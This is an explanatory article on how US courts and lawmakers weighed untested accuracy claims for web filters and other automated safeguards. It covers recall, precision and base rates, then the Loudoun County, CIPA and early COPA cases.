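# How courts and legislators have relied on untested claims about filters and other automated safeguards

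## What a claim about filter accuracy says, and how it is tested

An automated safeguard is software that stops harmful or unlawful material or actions without a person deciding each case. The first kind most people encountered was the web filter of the 1990s, which kept pornography off school and library computers. Newer kinds search uploads for copyrighted songs, scan private messages for images of child abuse, estimate a user's age from a photograph, or check requests to an AI model and its answers and block the dangerous ones.

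Judges, legislators and regulators have had to decide how far to rely on filters and other automated safeguards. If filters on home computers protect children well, a court may find that a law against online pornography restricts speech unnecessarily. If scanners almost never flag innocent messages, a parliament may let companies scan everyone's messages. Decision-makers seldom see the software work on the material in question, so they depend on a statement from someone else, such as a vendor, an expert witness or a ministry, and it is often reduced to a single percentage. Some of these percentages came from careful tests, but others were untested, meaning that nobody had run a test that covered the cases at issue and that outsiders could inspect.

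### Four outcomes, several error rates

Software that either stops an item or lets it pass can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Item should be stopped | Item should pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard stops it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Safeguard lets it pass** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The common measures are all fractions of these four counts, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

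- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all target material that the safeguard catches.
- Underblocking rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of target material that gets through. It equals one minus recall.
- Overblocking rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all acceptable material that the safeguard stops.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of everything stopped or flagged that really is target material.

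Recall and precision come from research on search engines. Lecture notes from Birkbeck, University of London, give the same two formulas for documents that a search returns. *A Survey on Security Metrics*, a 2016 review of computer security, calls the overblocking rate the false-positive or false-alarm rate.

Lawyers have used "overblocking" for two different fractions. Becker (2002), in *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, wrote for a three-judge federal court ruling on filters in American public libraries, and explained the measures with a collection of 1,000 animal pictures. Software picks out 100 of them as dogs, and 80 are dogs, so its precision is 80 per cent. Becker equated the other 20 per cent with overblocking. If the collection holds 200 dogs, the software has found 80 of them, so its recall is 40 per cent. The statistician Philip Stark, who measured filters for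 the US Justice Department a few years later, counted overblocking in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* as the share of clean pages that a filter blocks. The dog software wrongly picks 20 of the 800 pictures of other animals, so its overblocking rate on that definition is 2.5 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

The same software gives the right answer for 860 of the 1,000 pictures, so a salesman could also call it 86 per cent accurate. Accuracy in this sense is (TP + TN) divided by the total number of cases, and when the target is rare, it can be high even if the system misses most of what it is looking for. A lecture example from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2022) has 1,000 documents, of which ten are relevant. A search tool that returns only one relevant document scores 99.1 per cent on accuracy, with a recall of 10 per cent. The National Research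 Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical case of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector better than any the evidence supports. If the threshold is set to avoid flagging loyal staff, the test classifies over 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass.

"99 per cent accurate" may therefore mean that a filter catches 99 per cent of the target material, that it leaves 99 per cent of acceptable material alone, that 99 per cent of its flags are right, or that it decides 99 per cent of all items correctly. A filter can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found similar ambiguity in published papers on detecting computer intrusions, which used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of innocent events flagged, the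 share of alarms that were false, or even the share of attacks missed. One survey had compared figures from such papers as if they measured the same thing. The library court declined to credit an expert's underblocking figures chiefly because he had divided by the wrong total.

### When the target is rare

Suppose a platform carries 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its scanner has a recall of 99 per cent and flags 1 per cent of innocent messages. The scanner catches 990 abusive messages and misses ten, but it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 innocent ones. Only 990 of the 100,980 flagged messages are abusive, which is a precision of about 1 per cent. If engineers cut the share of innocent messages it flags to 0.1 per cent, the scanner still produces 9,999 false flags, and precision rises to about 9 per cent. For half of the flags to be right, the scanner would have to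 flag only about one innocent message in 10,000.

The first version of this scanner catches 99 per cent of the abuse, leaves 99 per cent of innocent messages alone and classifies 99 per cent of all messages correctly. Its vendor could truthfully call it "99 per cent accurate" in any of these three senses, even though 99 of every 100 flags would be false. A scanner that never flagged anything would classify more messages correctly, 99.99 per cent of them.

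The quantity that drives the result is the base rate, meaning how common the target is in the stream. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the overblocking rate, then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. People tend to overlook this, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security and argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detection system. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces the calculation for students. In it, a monitored system produces a million records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all 20 must raise false alarms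 on no more than about one in 100,000 innocent records. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real. Recall has much less effect. Lowering it from 100 to 70 per cent at the stricter setting reduces the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58 per cent.

The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than expected, which the paper attributes to the base rate. It favours accepting the false alarms and employing analysts to sift them, since tighter settings would miss real attacks. That is reasonable where there are enough analysts. Erbacher calculated the staffing needed for a large network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, with software that wrongly flags 0.37 per cent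 of data packets. The software would produce some 440,000 false alarms an hour, and an analyst can clear about 12 an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 people. The National Research Council pointed out that medicine does use imperfect screening tests, but usually for conditions that are less rare, and with either a much more accurate test or a better second one to follow a positive result. The polygraph has no such second test. A human reviewer might provide one for a message scanner, but would then read thousands of innocent people's messages.

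Most safeguards have an adjustable threshold, and a setting that raises recall also raises the overblocking rate. In the National Research Council's example, a setting that catches eight of the ten spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, while one that fails only 39 loyal employees catches two spies. Becker illustrated the trade-off with two extreme filters. One blocks only a single pornographic site, so it never blocks a page wrongly. The other allows only the *Sesame Street* site, so no pornography gets through. A vendor's recall figure is therefore of little use to a decision-maker without the overblocking rate at the same setting. Choosing the setting is also partly a value judgment, because someone has to weigh a missed image of abuse against a false accusation.

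### The material behind the number

A rate measured on one set of pages or messages may not hold on another. Stark's work shows this unusually clearly because the team ran the same filters on web pages from several sources in 2005 and 2006. The table gives the results for the strictest filter, AOL's "Mature Teen" setting.

| Source of the pages | Share that were adult pages | Adult pages blocked | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked for each adult page blocked |
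|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of the Google and MSN search indexes | 1.1% | about 91% | 23–24% | 22–23 |
| Results of a sample of AOL, MSN and Yahoo searches | 1.7% | about 94% | about 13% | 7.6 |
| Results of the most popular searches | 14.1% | over 98% | about 20% | 1.1 |

AOL could have truthfully quoted any of these rows. Adult material made up nearly half of what the filter blocked among popular searches, compared with about one blocked page in 24 in the index samples. Most of that gap comes from the base rate, but the filter's recall also differed, perhaps because vendors pay most attention to the most visited sites. A judge worried about how much lawful speech a filter blocks has reason to look at the index, while one worried about what a child is likely to encounter should look at the searches.

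The pages in each of these tests were chosen at random, except for the popular searches, where Stark's team used the whole list. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, advise American judges to ask for a list that matches the population of interest and a random selection from it. The alternative is a convenience sample, made up of whatever the tester could easily get, and a large convenience sample can still be misleading. Kaye and Stern give the example of the *Literary Digest* magazine, which in 1936 used 2.4 million replies to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57 per cent to 43. Roosevelt won with 62 per cent. The magazine had taken names from telephone books and club rosters, which favoured the well-off. Among the filter studies that the opposing expert cited in Stark's case, one took its pages from a Google search for "free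 adult sex", which presumably turns up sites that are among the easiest for a filter to recognise. Another used at most 30 pages.

The library court gave little weight to two studies based on lists compiled from keyword searches, and preferred two that used logs of pages library visitors had requested. But the court thought the logs understated both kinds of error, because the visitors knew that a filter was running and may have avoided doubtful sites.

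A developer's own test set deserves the most suspicion, since the developer may have tuned the software on similar material. Kaye and Stern want classifiers tested on data from a different source, and tested again as conditions change. They describe a study of software for diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases; accuracy fell when other researchers put such cases back. Researchers building software to detect COVID-19 from chest scans unwittingly used scans of children as their examples of healthy lungs, and the software learned to recognise children. Test sets also tend to contain a much higher proportion of the target than real traffic does. Erbacher mentions one in which 40 per cent of the cases were attacks, and a precision figure from such a set can't be used to predict precision in service.

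Someone must also decide the right answer for each item in the test. In the library case, the government's expert and three helpers, two of them temporary staff, compared blocked sites with the filter companies' own category definitions. Those categories were much wider than the obscenity and child pornography that the statute covered for adult users, so a filter could correctly apply its maker's definition and still block material outside the statute. The expert also had not saved copies of the pages, so nobody could check the judgements afterwards. The right answer is even harder to establish for lie detectors, because investigators in real cases often never learn who was lying. The National Research Council concluded that both laboratory and field studies probably overstate how well the polygraph works in practice.

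All these tests measure ordinary use, so they provide little evidence about people who are trying to get round the safeguard. A random sample shows how often the software fails across typical cases, but somebody with a motive to evade it looks for untypical ones, and others can copy any method that person finds. Library visitors in 2002 could reach a blocked page through an "anonymizer", a site that fetched the page under a different address. A filter that did not block anonymizers might still have scored well on a month of logs. The National Research Council had the same worry about the polygraph, since the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to learn countermeasures. Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of case it contained.

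### How a figure reaches a court or a parliament

In an American trial, technical claims arrive mostly through expert witnesses. The judge first decides whether the evidence is admissible. Statistical studies generally are, according to Kaye and Stern, and the parties more often dispute how much weight they deserve. The court then makes findings of fact, its rulings on what is true. Higher courts seldom overturn these, so a finding about software can still stand after the version the witnesses tested has been replaced, and later judges may quote it as settled. The process can be thorough. In the library case, the court sat for eight days, heard 20 witnesses, compared four attempts to measure error rates and found flaws in every one.

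The two sides may also agree on some facts in advance, in what lawyers call a stipulation, and then no witness is cross-examined about them. Both sides can have reasons to accept a convenient number, so their agreement isn't evidence that anyone measured it.

When measurements of a filter's accuracy are poor or missing, the outcome of a case depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the litigation over the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law on commercial web pornography, Stark notes that the Justice Department had to show that the law was the least restrictive way of protecting children. Filters were the obvious alternative, so the department had to prove that they worked less well than the law, and any doubt about their performance counted against it. If the law's challengers had had the burden instead, the same weak evidence could have led to the opposite result.

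The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains scientific and technical evidence to American judges. Its chapter on AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), suggests asking whether a model's proposed use is the one its designers had in mind. The word "reliable" still causes confusion, because statisticians use it for an instrument that gives the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong, while courts usually mean evidence that they can rely on.

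Legislatures have weaker checks than courts. A witness at a committee hearing makes a statement and answers members' questions, usually without an opponent who has seen the data. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) repeats the psychologist David Lykken's example of a polygraph examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may well have been true, because examiners mostly test people when other evidence is weak, so there was rarely anything that could have shown him wrong. Untested claims can also reach lawmakers through impact assessments, the documents in which a government or the European Commission sets out the expected effects of a proposal. Officials can copy a company's figure into one, and lawmakers may then take it for the government's own finding.

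Five questions apply to every such claim, whichever route it took:

1. Who made it, and what did they stand to gain from it?
2. What did they measure: recall, overblocking, precision, plain accuracy, or nothing?
3. On what population did they measure it, and did that population include people trying to evade the safeguard?
4. Who could check the result? In the library case even the libraries could not inspect the filter companies' block lists, which were trade secrets.
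5. What did later measurement find?

An untested figure may still turn out to be roughly right. In that case the software was sound, but the court or parliament had no good reason to believe so at the time.

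## Library filters in the United States, 1998 to 2014

### X-Stop in Loudoun County

In October 1997 the library board of Loudoun County, Virginia, decided to filter every public internet terminal in its branches, for adults as well as children. Its policy covered child pornography, obscene material and anything "harmful to juveniles" under Virginia law. The library chose X-Stop, filtering software made by a small Californian company called Log-On Data. A residents' group, Mainstream Loudoun, sued the board that December, and the publishers of several blocked websites later joined the case.

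Log-On Data made several claims about how it compiled its list of blocked sites. According to *Defendant's Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff/Intervenors Motion for Summary Judgment* (1998), filed by the library's law firm, Venable, an array of fast computers called the "Mudcrawler" visited 2,757,000 sites an hour in search of pornography, and a person looked at each site before it went on the list. *The X-Stop Files*, by Jonathan Wallace, who became a plaintiff after X-Stop blocked his website, reports a further claim that the Mudcrawler was better at finding pornography than rival products. The plaintiffs' expert, Michael Welles, multiplied all 4.3 billion possible internet addresses by the 65,536 "ports" on each and concluded that nobody could search them all, but he admitted under questioning that websites use only one or two of those ports. At the advertised speed, a single pass over every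 address would take about 65 days, so the company's figure wasn't absurd. But neither the search speed nor the use of human reviewers measures how often the filter made mistakes.

The library had one test. Its expert, David Burt, a librarian who campaigned for filtering, ran four products on a sample of sites he considered likely to be found obscene and on other sites that were sexually explicit but not obscene.

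| Filter | Obscene sites blocked | Explicit but non-obscene sites left alone |
|---|---|---|
| SurfWatch | 98% | 46% |
| Cyber Patrol | 94% | 60% |
| X-Stop | 86% | 92% |
| I-Gear | 80% | 58% |

X-Stop missed more obscene sites than two of its rivals, but its overblocking rate on this sample was 8 per cent, compared with 40 to 54 per cent for the others. That was a good reason for a library that wanted to block only illegal material to prefer it. But the second group of sites contained only sexual material, so the test did not measure how X-Stop treated the rest of the web.

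The plaintiffs complained mostly about the rest of the web. OC Weekly, a Californian newspaper, listed the AIDS Quilt and a Quaker home page among the sites that X-Stop had blocked. *Historic decision applies First Amendment principles to Internet* (1998), by People For the American Way, the campaign group that brought the suit, added sites about sex education and Beanie Babies, a brand of soft toy. The library replied that early faults had caused most of these blocks. In February 1998 a staff member declared, in a statement published by Venable (1998), that the library had never used X-Stop's optional "foul word" blocker. By September the library's lawyers had acknowledged that the installation routine loaded this feature by default and that it had run by mistake in several branches. Some branches had also received the wrong blocking list for a time, one that included "alternative journals"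 on subjects such as holistic living. The library said these problems ended on 19 April 1998.

Neither side could establish what X-Stop blocked on a given day. Cassidy Sehgal, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported eight wrongly blocked sites at one branch on 2 February. Library staff tried the same eight on 6 February and reached five. In July Sehgal found 19 blocked sites at another branch and retested them the next day in front of the library's lawyers. Eight opened normally and 11 were still blocked. The lawyers took the change as a sign that Sehgal was unreliable, but it could equally mean that X-Stop's list of blocked sites was changing.

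Judge Leonie Brinkema of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against the library in November 1998 (*Loudon County VA ruling on blocking software*). The library had argued that the dispute over Burt's study was central to the case and required a trial. Brinkema ruled without a trial, which meant that the dispute couldn't affect the result. Samson's summary of the case, *Mainstream Loudoun v. Board of Trustees of the Loudoun County Library*, notes that the library had conceded that some blocked sites fell outside its own policy. The policy also held adults to a standard meant for children, and less restrictive measures were available, such as filtering only the terminals that children used. The library also had little evidence that it needed filters. Its brief described incidents in another Virginia library and in California, Florida and Texas, but none in Loudoun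 County.

Library staff in the Loudoun case had reviewed at least 172 sites, but only 13 of those reviews followed a visitor's formal request to unblock something. According to vLex's copy of the decision, *Mainstream Loudoun v. Bd. of Trustees of Loudoun*, the library had approved every request so far, but it had no time limit for answering and no procedure for telling visitors the outcome. X-Stop, the filter, had presumably been wrong all 13 times, but the requests could reflect either a rare fault or a common one that few people reported. After the ruling, the board kept the filter but let adults decide whether to use it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

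### A law with no accuracy standard

In 2000 Congress applied the same idea nationwide with the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which made filters a condition of two federal subsidies for internet access, the "E-rate" discounts for schools and libraries and a programme of library grants. Libraries received $58.5 million in discounts in the year to June 2002, and Congress set aside more than $149 million for the grants, according to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc* (2003), which upheld the law. Before CIPA, about 7 per cent of public libraries filtered all their terminals.

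To keep the money, a library had to certify that it used a "technology protection measure" on every computer with internet access, including those used only by staff. The measure had to protect everyone against obscene images and child pornography, and minors against images harmful to them. The statute defined it as "a specific technology that blocks or filters Internet access" to such material. The statute set no minimum recall and no limit on overblocking, and it did not require anyone to test a product. It also barred federal agencies from setting criteria for what was unsuitable for minors or reviewing a local decision about it.

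Libraries and schools told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the E-rate programme, that no product on the market could block everything the law covered. In its order of April 2001, the FCC presumed that Congress had not meant to penalise institutions that acted reasonably and in good faith, and said that its proceeding was not the place to decide whether filters were fully effective. It also left local communities to decide when a librarian should switch off a filter.

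A library could therefore comply by buying any recognised filter. When the law reached court, the judges had to guess how much a filter must block to "protect against access". Becker, writing for the three-judge court in 2002, thought a filter with only ten sites on its list would clearly fall short, but could not give a figure that would be enough.

### The trial of 2002

Library associations, library visitors and website publishers challenged CIPA on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. The trial focused on four filters: Cyber Patrol, N2H2, SmartFilter and Websense. Each checked the web address a visitor requested against its maker's list of addresses, which were sorted into categories such as "Nudity" or "Sex". The three makers that gave evidence each had between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses on their lists. Search engines could then reach about two billion web pages, and that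 number grew by about 1.5 million a day. The companies each had between eight and a few dozen reviewers.

Becker traced most of the errors to shortcuts the companies had to take because of these numbers. They often classified a whole site by its front page, so N2H2 blocked all of the news magazine Salon over one regular column about sex. The companies also blocked numerical addresses shared by thousands of unrelated sites, and they seldom rechecked a page after classifying it. Their automated tools searched text and could not recognise images, although CIPA covered only images.

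The main measurements came from the government's expert, Cory Finnell, a consultant who had earlier spent over a year building a reporting tool for N2H2. He took the logs of three libraries that already used filters and had a team look at every blocked site it could still open.

| Library and filter | Period of the log | Blocked sites judged | Wrongly blocked | Share wrongly blocked (95% confidence interval) |
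|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | August 2001 | 836 | 53 | 6.34% (4.69–7.99%) |
| Westerville, Websense | 1–3 October 2001 | 185 | 27 | 14.59% (9.51–19.68%) |
| Greenville, N2H2 | 2–15 August 2001 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.41% (4.33–6.55%) |

These percentages are the share of blocked sites that were blocked by mistake (one minus precision), not overblocking rates in the standard sense. They depend heavily on how many visitors look for pornography. If more do, the filter makes more correct blocks and the share of mistakes falls, even though the software treats innocent sites exactly as before.

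Finnell also reported underblocking rates for the two libraries whose logs included the sites visitors had reached. The team checked 159 unblocked sites from Westerville and found one that the filter should have stopped, or 0.6 per cent. In Greenville it found three among 254, or 1.2 per cent. The court refused to credit these figures. Finnell had divided the missed sites by all the sites the filter let through, nearly all of them innocent, instead of by all the sites it should have blocked.

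In the court's example of the animal photographs, the software misses 120 of the 200 dogs, an underblocking rate of 60 per cent. Finnell's method divides the 120 by the 900 pictures that the software left unselected, which gives 13 per cent. The gap between the two methods widens as the target gets rarer. Becker gave a second example with 1,010 websites, ten of them pornographic, and a filter that misses two of the ten and makes no other mistake. The standard method gives an underblocking rate of 20 per cent, and Finnell's gives 0.2 per cent. The body of the opinion swaps the numerator and denominator of Finnell's formula, and only a footnote has them in the right places.

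Finnell could have estimated the standard rates from the full logs. The opinion doesn't say how many different unblocked sites visitors reached in Greenville during the fortnight, so the figure of 50,000 used here is invented. If 1.2 per cent of those sites were misses, the filter let through about 590 sites that it should have blocked and rightly blocked 1,520, which gives an underblocking rate of 28 per cent. On the same assumption, the 87 wrongly blocked sites were about 0.2 per cent of the acceptable sites that visitors asked for. The underblocking rate would then be far higher than Finnell reported, and the overblocking rate far lower. In any case, three misses in a sample of 254 are too few for a firm estimate, and the court's own interval for the 1.2 per cent figure ran from zero to 2.51 per cent.

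### Why the court called Finnell's rates a minimum

The court accepted the overblocking figures only as lower bounds. Its most practical complaint was that Finnell had not saved the pages from the study. In cross-examination, the plaintiffs' lawyers presented images of sites that Finnell's team had counted as correctly blocked. Finnell agreed that the images showed nothing objectionable and suggested that the sites must have changed since the study, which may have been true.

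The court also objected that Finnell had counted each site once, however many people had tried to open it. In Tacoma, the 2,812 blocked requests were for 895 sites, and the team could still open 836 of them. Counting sites instead of requests certainly understated how often the filter had wrongly blocked someone. Its effect on the percentage of blocks that were wrong is less clear, since a pornographic site that 50 visitors tried to open also counted once.

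A similar doubt applies to the argument that visitors who knew about the filter avoided borderline sites. These visitors may also have stopped looking for pornography, which would have reduced the number of correct blocks in the log and raised the share of mistakes. The strongest reason to treat the rates as minimums was that the filter makers' categories included ordinary nudity, which CIPA did not cover for adults, so many blocks that Finnell counted as correct were mistakes under the statute.

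David Biek, who ran Tacoma's main library, had studied the same filter with the same settings. He took a random sample of 786 addresses from the 3,733 blocks in October 2000. About 2 per cent were wrongly blocked under Cyber Patrol's definitions, and about 4 per cent under the library's own policy. Biek had not kept the pages or the raw data either, so the court could not tell why his result was a third of Finnell's.

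### Edelman's list

For *Expert Report and Appendices for Multnomah County Public Library*, Benjamin Edelman, then a Harvard student working for the plaintiffs, looked for individual pages that filters had wrongly blocked. He collected more than 500,000 web addresses, mainly from sections of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government". Between February and October 2001, a program ran them all through the four filters and saved copies of the pages that any filter blocked. This produced a list of 6,777 probable errors.

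The wrongly blocked sites had no obvious pattern. All four products blocked a site about bad breath. Cyber Patrol also blocked the site of a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a site for aspiring dentists. N2H2 classified a page promoting federalism in Uganda as pornography and the site of a Massachusetts town selectman as nudity.

Joseph Janes, who taught library science at the University of Washington, then drew a random sample from the list and had 16 reviewers judge whether a librarian might send someone to each site. One reviewer dropped out, which left 699 sites. The reviewers approved 474 of them, or 67.8 per cent, rejected 165 and could not find the other 60. The government objected that the procedure favoured approval, because a site with two "yes" votes in the first round was not reviewed again, but a site with even one "no" was. The court thought the objection fair and discounted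 the numbers somewhat. On the other hand, usefulness to a library was a demanding test, since a page can fail it without being pornography.

Neither study produced an error rate for the web as a whole. Edelman had chosen sections of the directory where any block was likely to be a mistake, and had added and removed some sites at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers, so dividing 6,777 by 500,000 gives a number with no clear meaning. The list did show that at least several thousand pages had been wrongly blocked, and anyone could inspect the saved copies. The court reasoned that Edelman had tried only about one in 4,000 of the pages on the searchable web, and found that each filter wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands. That inference was sensible, but nobody had measured how many pages each filter wrongly blocked across the web.

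The best confirmation of Edelman's list came from SurfControl, the maker of Cyber Patrol. After Edelman published the list in October 2001, his records showed that a SurfControl employee had visited the page. When he repeated the test early in 2002, Cyber Patrol had unblocked almost 93 per cent of the listed pages it had previously blocked. Websense and N2H2 still blocked 76 and 55 per cent, respectively, of the listed pages they had blocked. Becker concluded that SurfControl had in effect admitted to 6,302 errors, which is 93 per cent of the full list of 6,777 pages. But the full list included pages blocked by any of the four filters, and the 93 per cent applied only to those Cyber Patrol had blocked, so the court had used the wrong denominator, much as Finnell had.

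### What the court decided without measurements

In May 2002 the three judges struck down CIPA's conditions for libraries. They found filters "relatively cheap and effective" against pornography, but held that any filter good enough to comply would also block a large amount of lawful speech. They relied heavily on Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist who studied automatic classification and testified that no software could reliably tell obscene images from lawful ones. Their findings of fact also included a forecast that no technical solution would arrive in the foreseeable future.

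The judges also held that libraries had less restrictive options, such as privacy screens or a librarian's tap on the shoulder of someone viewing illegal material. Nobody had measured how well these worked. None of the libraries the government presented as examples had kept systematic records of misconduct before and after installing a filter, and no study compared filters with the alternatives. The government lost on this point because it carried the burden of proof.

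As a fallback, the government argued that librarians could correct any mistake. CIPA allowed them to disable a filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", though libraries with E-rate discounts could do so only for adults. The court examined how this worked in practice and was not persuaded. Greenville had received 28 requests to unblock a site since August 2000, Westerville fewer than ten since 1999, and Fulton County in Georgia about six a year. Finnell's team had found 87 wrongly blocked sites in Greenville in a single fortnight, so the low number of requests there did not mean that the filter rarely erred. The judges concluded that people were reluctant to ask. One witness, who had researched breast surgery for his mother, said that he would have been too embarrassed.

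### The Supreme Court sets the error rates aside

The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003 by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a plurality of four justices, did not dispute the trial court's findings about the software. He repeated its finding that filters blocked many pages no rational person would call pornographic. He assumed for the sake of argument that such errors raise a constitutional problem, but wrote that any concern was "dispelled by the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled".

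On this view it hardly matters whether a filter is wrong about 5 per cent of its blocks or 50, provided that an adult can have it turned off on request, so the safeguard that counts is the librarian. The plurality's evidence about how librarians in thousands of libraries would behave was mainly an untested claim by the Solicitor General, the government's advocate, who told the justices at the hearing that a librarian could unblock a site or switch off the filter, and that visitors would not have to explain why.

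Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer supplied the other two votes, and both relied on adults being able to have the filter disabled. Kennedy wrote that there was little to the case if a librarian would do this "without significant delay". He dismissed the trial court's remark that unblocking could take days, because it came from the introduction to the opinion and did not appear to be a specific finding. But according to the findings of fact in Becker, unblocking decisions at the government's own example libraries sometimes took between 24 hours and a week, though a few of those libraries might let someone use an unfiltered staff computer under supervision, at a librarian's discretion.

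Justice David Souter, in a dissent joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, noted that the statute allowed libraries to disable the filter but did not require them to, and that the FCC had refused to set a rule. He would not have objected to the law if adults could get an unfiltered terminal just by asking. Justice John Paul Stevens, also dissenting, argued that people who cannot see what a filter hides cannot know whether it is worth asking for access.

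The plurality had a substantial argument that did not depend on the Solicitor General's statements. Libraries have always chosen what to stock, most of them exclude pornography, and nobody asks a court to review each decision not to buy a book. If choosing websites is the same kind of activity, a library needs only a reasonable policy, and a filter can be reasonable even if it makes many mistakes. A library that approved every site individually would have to exclude most of the web. The plurality also doubted the alternatives, reasoning that staff monitoring is more intrusive than a filter and that privacy screens make pornography easier to view. Breyer compared the burden of asking a librarian to unblock a site with the familiar routine of requesting a book from closed stacks.

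The government also benefited because the plaintiffs had challenged the law as a whole, before it had taken effect in most libraries. Evidence that libraries were slow to unblock sites in 2002 did not prove that they would stay slow once the federal government had told them they could simply switch the filter off. Kennedy, Breyer and Souter noted that someone could sue again if a particular library made access difficult in practice.

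### Later tests of school and library filters

The justices could have consulted a better study than any presented at the trial. In December 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues. They imitated teenagers searching for 24 health topics and for pornography, and sorted the results by content. They then ran 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic sites through seven filters, six common in schools and libraries and one for home use. The average blocking rates varied sharply with the filters' settings.

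| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography only | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

At the least restrictive setting, the filters did fairly well, and the results support Congress's belief that they could be reasonably effective. Even at that setting, though, they blocked about one in ten of the health sites that came up in searches for certain terms, such as "condoms". Moving to the strictest setting increased the blocking of health sites seventeenfold and caught hardly any more pornography. An administrator's choice of setting therefore mattered far more than the choice of product, but neither CIPA nor the FCC regulated the setting.

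*Internet Blocking in Public Schools*, a June 2003 study by the Online Policy Group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found a similar spread. Both organisations campaign against online censorship. They searched for topics from the official curricula of three states and tested nearly a million pages against two filters common in schools, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl. The filters blocked between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the search results at their least restrictive settings and up to 70 per cent at their most restrictive. The higher figure includes pages that the software categorised correctly but that schools had no legal duty to block, so it reflects the policy of blocking many categories as well as the software's accuracy.

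The lawsuit that Kennedy had anticipated came from rural Washington State. The North Central Regional Library District, which had 28 branches across five counties, filtered every public terminal and would not turn the filter off for adults, though it would consider requests to unblock particular sites. In 2006 the ACLU sued on behalf of Sarah Bradburn, two other library users and a gun rights organisation whose magazine site the filter had blocked. *Bradburn v. North Central Regional Library District* tested whether adults were entitled to what the Solicitor General had described.

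In 2010 the Washington Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the policy was consistent with the free speech clause of the state constitution, reasoning that a library that filters the web is making a decision about its collection. A federal judge rejected the plaintiffs' First Amendment claim in 2012. Both rulings rest on the plurality's comparison of filtering with choosing books, and neither required the easy disabling on which Kennedy and Breyer had based their votes. The rulings bind few libraries outside the district, but they show that a library could refuse to switch off its filter, keep its federal money and win in court.

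In 2014 the American Library Association, which had been the lead plaintiff against CIPA, reviewed the law's first decade in *Fencing Out Knowledge*, a report by Kristen Batch. It drew on existing research and expert discussion and included no new test of filters. Batch found that schools and libraries routinely blocked far more than the statute required, including social networks and other interactive sites, because some administrators misunderstood the law and others preferred to be cautious. This most affected children who had no internet connection at home and so no way around the filter.

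## The Child Online Protection Act and the finding that filters block 95 per cent, 1996 to 2009

In the library cases, the government defended filters and civil liberties groups attacked them. The two sides swapped positions in a longer dispute about laws that made it a crime to show pornography to children online. The ACLU argued that Congress did not need to threaten website owners with prison, because parents could install filters, and the Justice Department had to argue that filters weren't good enough.

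### A forecast and a misquotation

The first of these laws, the Communications Decency Act of February 1996, carried up to two years in prison for displaying "patently offensive" material online where people under 18 could see it. Three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked it that June in *ACLU v. Reno* (Sloviter, Buckwalter and Dalzell, 1996). The two sides had agreed on the first 48 paragraphs of the findings of fact, which describe how the internet worked. In a later paragraph, the judges forecast, based on existing software and despite its limitations, that a reasonably effective way for parents to keep sexual material from their children would soon be widely available. The Supreme Court agreed in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) that the law was unconstitutional and quoted the forecast. Neither court cited an error rate for the software then on sale.

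The prediction about availability came true. By 2006 most internet providers offered a filter, AOL gave its own away even to non-customers, and Microsoft was building one into Vista, its next operating system. It took much longer to examine whether filters had become "reasonably effective".

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which applied only to commercial material on the web. The penalty for making material "harmful to minors" available to anyone under 17 was a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. A website owner had a defence if the site asked for a credit card, an adult access code or some other reasonable proof of age.

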